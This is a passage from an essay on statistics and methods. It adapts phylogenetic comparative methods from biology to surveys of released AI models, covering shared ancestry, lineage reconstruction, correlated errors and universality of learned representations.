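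The four species show that evidence can be weak even when the regression errors are independent. The ordinary regression line leaves errors of 0.84, −1.12, 1.12 and −0.84 for A, B, C and D. The errors within each pair have opposite signs, so they lack the similarity between relatives that would call for a correction. With only two groups, a line can always pass through both averages, so it accounts for the difference between them. On the original tree, with internal branches of length 24, maximum likelihood therefore estimates λ as 0 and returns the slope of 0.96. With internal branches of length 1, no value of λ between 0 and 1 brings the correlation below 0.88. Four species are far too few for a reliable estimate, but Uyeda and colleagues likewise conclude that estimating λ does not solve the single-event problem.

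The right method also depends on what causes what. In one example, large birds are less abundant than small ones with the same migratory behavior, but migratory birds are both larger and more abundant than non-migratory ones. If body size affects whether a species migrates, ordinary regression correctly estimates the total effect of size on abundance, including its effect through migration. If migration affects body size and the biologist has no data on migration, PGLS is the better method because it accounts for the inherited influence of migration. The data can be identical in both cases, so a statistical test can't determine which is true.

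### Testing for single events

Uyeda and colleagues recommend comparing the proposed relation with a model in which both traits just shifted on the same branch. If X affects Y, the two should also be related within each group, whereas they should be unrelated there if the shift explains everything. In the four-species example, X and Y are negatively related within both pairs, which counts against a positive effect of X on Y.

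A simpler check is to look for outlying contrasts, which can reveal events that happened only once, as Huey and colleagues note. Some biologists omit any contrast whose studentized residual (its distance from the regression line, scaled by its expected error) is beyond ±3. This rule would remove the contrast of 5 in the 40-species example. But Cooper and colleagues call the cutoff arbitrary and say it became a convention with little justification. Biologists can also use error distributions that allow for occasional large jumps, so that one extreme contrast has less influence on the slope.

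For larger trees, Uyeda and colleagues combine a hypothesis with an automatic search for shifts in the trait that the hypothesis doesn't explain. They tested this on 22 lizard species. An earlier study of these species had concluded that how a species escapes predators influences its proportion of fast muscle fibers. Their model predicts each species' muscle composition as a weighted average of two predictions, one from escape behavior and one from shifts anywhere in the tree. The search found one well-supported shift, on the branch leading to the horned lizards, which are unusual in many other ways. Escape behavior still received intermediate weight, so the original conclusion held up, but part of its apparent support came from that single branch.

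## Surveys of released models and their shared ancestry

Few researchers can afford to train a large network once, let alone with several seeds and architectures. Many therefore study models that others have trained and released. Hugging Face, the largest public repository, held about 3.3 million models in November 2026, according to Ritch (2026) in *Spanner*. A survey of released models can cover sizes, datasets and designs that no single laboratory would train. But nobody chose these combinations for comparison. Developers who adopt a new architecture often change the data and the training objective too, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate. Many released models are also fine-tuned from a few others, and related models may share a property only because they inherited it.

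### Shared dimensions in 162 vision models

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. They found a set of dimensions that the networks shared, and fewer than ten of these per network accounted for most of its similarity to activity in the human brain. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, a group that includes Bonner, then asked what the shared dimensions contain and which parts of the training setup they depend on. Their procedure has six steps:

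1. Record the next-to-last layer of each of 162 models on 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of photographs in each model with an RBF kernel.
3. Approximate the similarity table S by WWᵀ, where W has 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, which gives every photograph a weight. One dimension might give high weights to animals, for example.
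4. For each pair of models, match the 50 dimensions one to one and score each match by its squared cosine.
5. Calibrate each score by shuffling, as Gröger and colleagues do, with 1,000 shuffles of the photographs in one model and the 95th percentile as the threshold.
6. Average each dimension's scores over the other 161 models. This average is its universality score.

The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54. To find the highest score they could expect, Mahner and colleagues repeated the factorization of each model from five random starts. The median agreement between these repeats was 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of this ceiling. Each model's repeats all used the same trained network. A ceiling based on networks retrained from new seeds would probably be lower, as they acknowledge, and the top dimensions would then be closer to it.

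Raters looked at the photographs with the highest weights in 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones, which mostly grouped photographs by the kind of object. However, universal dimensions were not more prominent, since removing one from a model's similarity table did about as much damage as removing a model-specific one.

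Because the score is an average, 0.54 could mean a fairly good match in every model or a perfect match in just over half of them. A large group of similar models can also raise the score. A dimension shared perfectly by 33 related models and absent from all others would score 32/161, or 0.20, which is about the average for all the trained models.

### What the controls rule out

Mahner and colleagues ran the same procedure on representations that no training had shaped.

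| Representation | Compared with | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Each other | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Image pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Each other | 0.223 |

The score for noise is slightly above zero because about 5% of chance matches exceed the threshold. The low scores for pixels and untrained networks show that the dimensions the trained models share are mostly learned. But untrained networks resembled one another at least as much as trained ones did, much as Usama and Chang found for language models, so the average of 0.196 is not evidence that training makes networks more alike overall. Training seems to replace one set of shared dimensions with another.

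Mahner and colleagues also recomputed their ranking of models by average universality in three other ways. The correlation with the original ranking was 0.81 when they used photographs of objects in cluttered scenes, typically 0.97 when they kept a random fifth of the models, and 0.83 when they scored each model only against models from other architectural families.

The last check is the most relevant to ancestry, but it leaves two gaps. First, a correlation can show that the scores kept their order but not their size, since halving every score would still give a correlation of 1. Second, models in different architectural families can share ancestry. If a developer builds an object detector on the weights of a released ResNet-50, the two can count as different families although one descends from the other. Models in different families also share training data, since at least 64 of the 162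 models learned to classify the same photographs, ImageNet-1K.

### Comparing models that differ in one respect

Mahner and colleagues took most of their models from a set that Conwell and colleagues assembled in 2024 to compare vision networks with the brain. The set contains groups of models that differ mainly in one part of the training setup, which allows comparisons somewhat like those in a planned experiment. The p-values in the table are corrected for multiple tests.

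| What differed | Models | Corrected p | Estimated effect on universality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, among ImageNet-1K classifiers | 64 | 0.33 | 7% of variance |
| Type of task, same architecture and images | 23 | < 0.001 | 60% of variance |
| Contrastive or other self-supervised objective | 10 | 0.065 | 1.76 standard deviations |
| Training with or without captions | 9 | 0.43 | 38% of variance |
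| ImageNet-1K or the larger ImageNet-21K | 12 | > 0.99 | −0.18 standard deviations |

A contrastive objective trains a network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image and different ones to other images. Mahner and colleagues conclude that none of these factors alone accounts for universality, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. The type of task had a large effect, and object and scene classification produced the most universal dimensions. The architecture result is compatible with architecture explaining anywhere from none to 29% of the variance. The correction appears to have multiplied each p-value by five, so the contrastive comparison would have had p = 0.013 on its own. With only nine or ten models, a test can easily miss a real effect.

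To test the effect of training data, they also compared seven models that had the same architecture and objective but were trained on different collections of captioned web images. Their universality varied less than that of seven models drawn at random from the whole set (p = 0.009). The shared architecture and objective could have made them alike, so this result doesn't show that data is unimportant. In another group of four models that differed only in their data, the one trained on faces alone scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

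The score also measures how typical a model is of this particular collection. Because the collection contains so many ImageNet classifiers, models that resemble them will tend to score well.

Models with more universal dimensions better predicted the activity of neurons in a visual area of macaque monkeys (r = 0.74) and people's choices of the odd one out among three objects (r = 0.76). Brains don't inherit weights from models, so descent can't explain this agreement. Some of it may not require training, because untrained networks with more universal dimensions also better predicted the human choices (r = 0.67), but not the monkey data (r = 0.06).

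### How many independent models a family is worth

If n models have the same variance in some property, and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Suppose a survey includes twenty models, ten fine-tuned from each of two unrelated bases, and ρ is 0.9 within a family. Each family is worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.9), or 1.1 independent models, so the whole survey is worth about 2.2. More fine-tunes barely help, since a family can never be worth more than 1/ρ, which is 1.11 here.

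Adding one model from a third, unrelated base helps much more, but only if the researcher weights the models properly. A plain average of the 21 models is as informative as 2.4 independent models. A weighted average that gives less weight to each member of a large family, as phylogenetic methods do, is as informative as 3.2.

Biologists face the same problem with shared ancestry. In most of the tests in *Extracting useful information about reversible evolutionary processes from irreversible evolutionary accumulation models* (2026), allowing for ancestry hardly changed the estimates. It matters more for their uncertainty.

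The value of ρ depends on the property. Fine-tuned models may keep nearly all of their base's early features but differ widely in tone. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured ρ for forecasting errors. Copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, at which ten models would be equivalent to about 2.2.

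Some of that correlation arises because all models fail on hard questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that separating question difficulty from model similarity requires models that disagree. In a collection with little diversity, its statistical model attributed agreement to question difficulty, and OpenAI's models did not look correlated. When the researchers added more diverse models to a collection, the estimated correlation among the original models rose. A survey of only closely related models can therefore underestimate how similar they are.

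### A universal subspace, or an inherited one?

The strongest claims from surveys concern the weights. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 1,200 models in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* and proposed that networks with the same architecture converge on a small set of directions in weight space, largely regardless of their starting weights and data. For each layer, they stacked the weight matrices of many models, subtracted an average, and found the few directions that explain most of the remaining variance.

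About 500 of the models are LoRA adapters for one language model, Mistral-7B. A LoRA adapter leaves the base model's weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so all 500 have the same parent. The other main groups are about 500 vision transformers, 200 GPT-2 models, 50 LLaMA-3-8B models and 8 Flan-T5 models. The adapters make up 40% of this total. The LLaMA models are probably fine-tunes, because LLaMA-3-8B is a single released model and training fifty networks of that size from scratch would be extremely expensive. Kaushik and colleagues, however, describe both the LLaMA models and the vision transformers as having different initializations. If the GPT-2 and Flan-T5 models are also fine-tunes, at least 60% of the models share a parent with the others in their group.

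Full fine-tunes of a common parent could share a subspace because most of each weight matrix still comes from the parent. Ritch found that the weights of Qwen3-1.7B, a chat model, typically differ from those of its base by 9% of their size, so the squared difference is less than 1% of the weights' total squared size. Subtracting the complete average matrix would remove the base, but Kaushik and colleagues subtract only an average vector when they decompose only one side of a matrix. Most of the base's structure therefore stays in the data and can produce the shared directions.

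The adapters contain only the changes, so the base's own weights can't dominate them. But the base also influences the changes. Near the starting weights θ₀, a network's output is approximately

f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

and gradient training can move the weights only along combinations of the gradients ∇f(x; θ₀). These gradients depend on the base, so its descendants tend to move within the same set of directions. Kaushik and colleagues use this approximation in their own theory, which they present as motivation and not as proof. It doesn't explain why so few directions are enough, which they establish by experiment.

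Kaushik and colleagues report the same pattern in collections of networks trained from scratch, including ResNet-50 classifiers. This is the evidence against inheritance, and it should count for far more than the 500 adapters. A direct test would be to fine-tune two separately trained base models of the same architecture on the same tasks, align their coordinates, and check whether the directions found in one family explain the changes in the other. They should if the subspace is universal, but they should explain little beyond chance if it is inherited.

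### Reconstructing a model's lineage

Researchers need to know how models are related before they can correct for shared ancestry. The simplest source is the label in which a developer names a model's parent when uploading it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these labels to build family trees from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its eighteen direct children had children of their own.

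The labels listing each model's parent can be missing or wrong. Ritch compared 101 of them with the models' weights and found two models that appeared unrelated to their listed parents. In other cases, the label listed a relative of the parent instead. Eight models listed as fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B were much closer to the base version that Qwen3-1.7B descends from.

Other methods infer relatedness from models' outputs. PhyloLM, by Yax and colleagues, gives models the same prompts and compares how often each produces each continuation. It applies a genetic distance that biologists use to compare populations, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLM DNA*. If two models produce a token with probabilities p and q, the distance is −ln(Σpq / √(Σp² × Σq²)), where the sums run over tokens and prompts. Wu and colleagues instead turned whole responses into vectors that capture their meaning,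 and used the distances between 305 models to draw an evolutionary tree.

Methods that compare models' outputs work even when the weights are secret, but they can't distinguish descent from other causes of similar behavior. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs, so the student may behave like the teacher without inheriting any of its weights. Two models from one company may also behave alike because they had similar training data.

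Ritch's method, Spanner, compares models by their weights. It expresses each layer as a table of relations between tokens, because comparing the weights directly would fail for the reasons given at the start, such as rotations of the residual stream. If E holds the token embeddings and F is a matrix that describes one layer, the table is EFEᵀ. A rotation R changes E to ER and F to RᵀFR, so the table becomes ERRᵀFRRᵀEᵀ, which equals EFEᵀ. Spanner then measures the angle between the spaces spanned by the two models' tables. The angle is 0 for models that differ only by such symmetries and approaches π/2, or 1.571, for unrelated ones. Deleting 4 of a model's 28 layers puts it at an angle of arccos √(24/28), or 0.388, from the original.

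| Relationship | Median Spanner distance | Median PhyloLM distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Continued pretraining | 1.441 | 0.430 |
| Distilled student and its teacher | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| Independent models, same laboratory | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Independent models, different laboratories | 1.568 | 1.159 |

PhyloLM places independent models from one laboratory closer together than models from different laboratories, while Spanner gives both kinds of pairs the same distance. The distillation figures come from only four pairs for Spanner and seven for PhyloLM. Spanner can also miss descent. Developers made Llama-3.2-1B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and training the smaller model further by distillation, yet Spanner's distance between the two is 1.565, almost the same as for unrelated models.

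Two Pythia runs show how quickly training can hide a common origin. They used nearly the same text, one with duplicates removed. Their distance was 0 at step 0, so they began with the same weights. It grew to 0.38 by step 512, 1.46 by step 4,000 and 1.55 by the end. Ritch takes this as evidence that Spanner responds to shared lineage and not to shared data. Someone who had only the finished models would probably treat the two runs as independent, so a distance near 1.57 can't establish that two models started from different random weights.

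### An effect that depends on the starting weights

An overlooked shared starting point can matter, depending on the property, as one experiment shows. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the same original model, the student, on them. The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time after it.

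The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, but it persisted between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly began training from the same initial weights. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, a student was trained on images of pure noise to imitate extra outputs of the teacher that had nothing to do with digits. The student learned to classify more than half of the digits correctly, but only when it started from the same weights as the teacher.

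A short calculation shows why shared starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher and student both start at θ₀, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs on any set of inputs then change by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that imitates those outputs takes a step proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher or at right angles to Δ, whatever the inputs are. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the calculation no longer guarantees this.

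Two models in a survey can therefore share a trait even though neither descends from the other and their training data contains no mention of it. If a model is trained on text written by a relative, the trait could pass from the relative to the model and be mistaken for convergence. Models with different starting weights are thus stronger replicates than models that differ only in training data.

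### Phylogenetic regression for models

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether larger language models represent numbers more clearly. Phylogenetic regression would use the model

score = b₀ + b₁ × log(size) + e,

where the errors e have a covariance matrix V. Models with unrelated bases get a covariance of zero, and two descendants of one base get a covariance that grows with the training they share.

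Spanner's squared distance could serve as the branch lengths. In one Pythia run, it was nearly proportional to the sum of the learning rates over the remaining steps (R² = 0.98), and the squared distances from small, independent changes roughly add, as variances do. But it can't exceed about 2.5, so it underestimates long branches. It also measures change in all the weights, which may not match change in how a model represents numbers. The researcher could estimate Pagel's λ to adjust the covariances.

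This regression doesn't help when the explanatory variable changed only once. Suppose that, in the survey of twenty models, one developer trained the first base with Muon and another trained the second with AdamW. Let the property have variance 1 and no relation to the optimizer. Within each family the standard deviation is √0.1, or 0.32, so an ordinary test gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of 0.14. The true standard deviation of that difference is 1.35, so a typical difference would appear to be nearly ten standard errors from zero. No statistical correction can fix this, because the two bases provide only two cases.

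The method is more useful when the variable changes in many lineages. To learn what chat training does to a feature, a researcher could compare the base and chat versions in twenty separate families, for twenty contrasts. A biologist must estimate the traits of a common ancestor, but the parent of a fine-tuned model is often available for download, so the researcher can subtract the parent's measured value from each child's. Ten fine-tunes of one base by developers who worked independently give ten cases of what fine-tuning does to that base, but only one case of what pretraining produces.

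The closest published work, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), examines whether models that share a developer, base architecture or size tend to make similar mistakes. It treats relatedness as an explanatory variable instead of a source of correlated noise.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much better two models' responses compress together than apart, after removing the effects of length and character frequency. Across ten groups of test questions, pairs that were more different by this measure gave the same wrong answer less often, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controls for ability and meaning. Their 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so they computed the uncertainty by resampling models instead of pairs. This comes closer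 to accounting for dependence between models, but it still treats two close relatives as independent.

Ritch calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole lineages. In one test of whether a common ancestor lies between two of its descendants, Spanner was right for 79% of 450 triples of models, with a 95% interval of 66% to 85%. If the triples were independent, the interval would be about 75% to 83%. The 450 triples therefore give about as much precision as 70 independent ones.

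### Where the parallel with biology breaks down

Most phylogenetic methods assume a tree, but developers can make a model with several parents by averaging the weights of existing models or combining their layers. Ritch compares this to hybridization and to gene transfer between species. Laufer and colleagues excluded merged models from their analysis of inheritance so that every model would have at most one parent.

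The regression can include merged models, because V can be any valid covariance matrix. If a merged model's trait were the average of two unrelated parents' traits, each with variance 1, its covariance with each parent would be 0.5. But traits rarely combine so simply, since averaging the weights of two networks with differently ordered units can produce a network that lacks the abilities of both. Distillation is harder to include because it can transfer behavior without transferring weights, and the amount transferred may differ from trait to trait.

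Brownian motion is also a doubtful model for fine-tuning. It predicts that siblings differ more than a parent and child do, because the expected squared changes along the two siblings' branches add up. Laufer and colleagues found that siblings instead shared more traits on average than a parent and child did, which suggests that developers tend to change models in the same direction. The traits came from the descriptions attached to models, such as license and language, so the finding may not hold for internal features.

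Models from separate lineages also learn from much of the same text. Felsenstein raised a similar problem for species that face the same weather, but here the shared text supplies what the models learn. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. It lists overlapping web text, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as possible explanations. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had models estimate unknown quantities, could not distinguish the error correlations within families from those between them. In both cases, a matrix V based on lineage alone would treat models from different families as independent. A second matrix for shared data would help, but the developers of many released models don't disclose what they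 trained on.

The greatest difference from biology is that researchers can train networks again with a different optimizer, data or starting weights, whereas biologists can't rerun the origin of mammals in a different climate. For example, training smaller networks while varying size, data and architecture one at a time could show why Fu and colleagues found a readable remainder mod 7 only in DeepSeek-V3, provided the effect appears in networks that small. Eight such networks with separate seeds would be eight independent cases, compared with about 2.2 for the twenty fine-tuned models.
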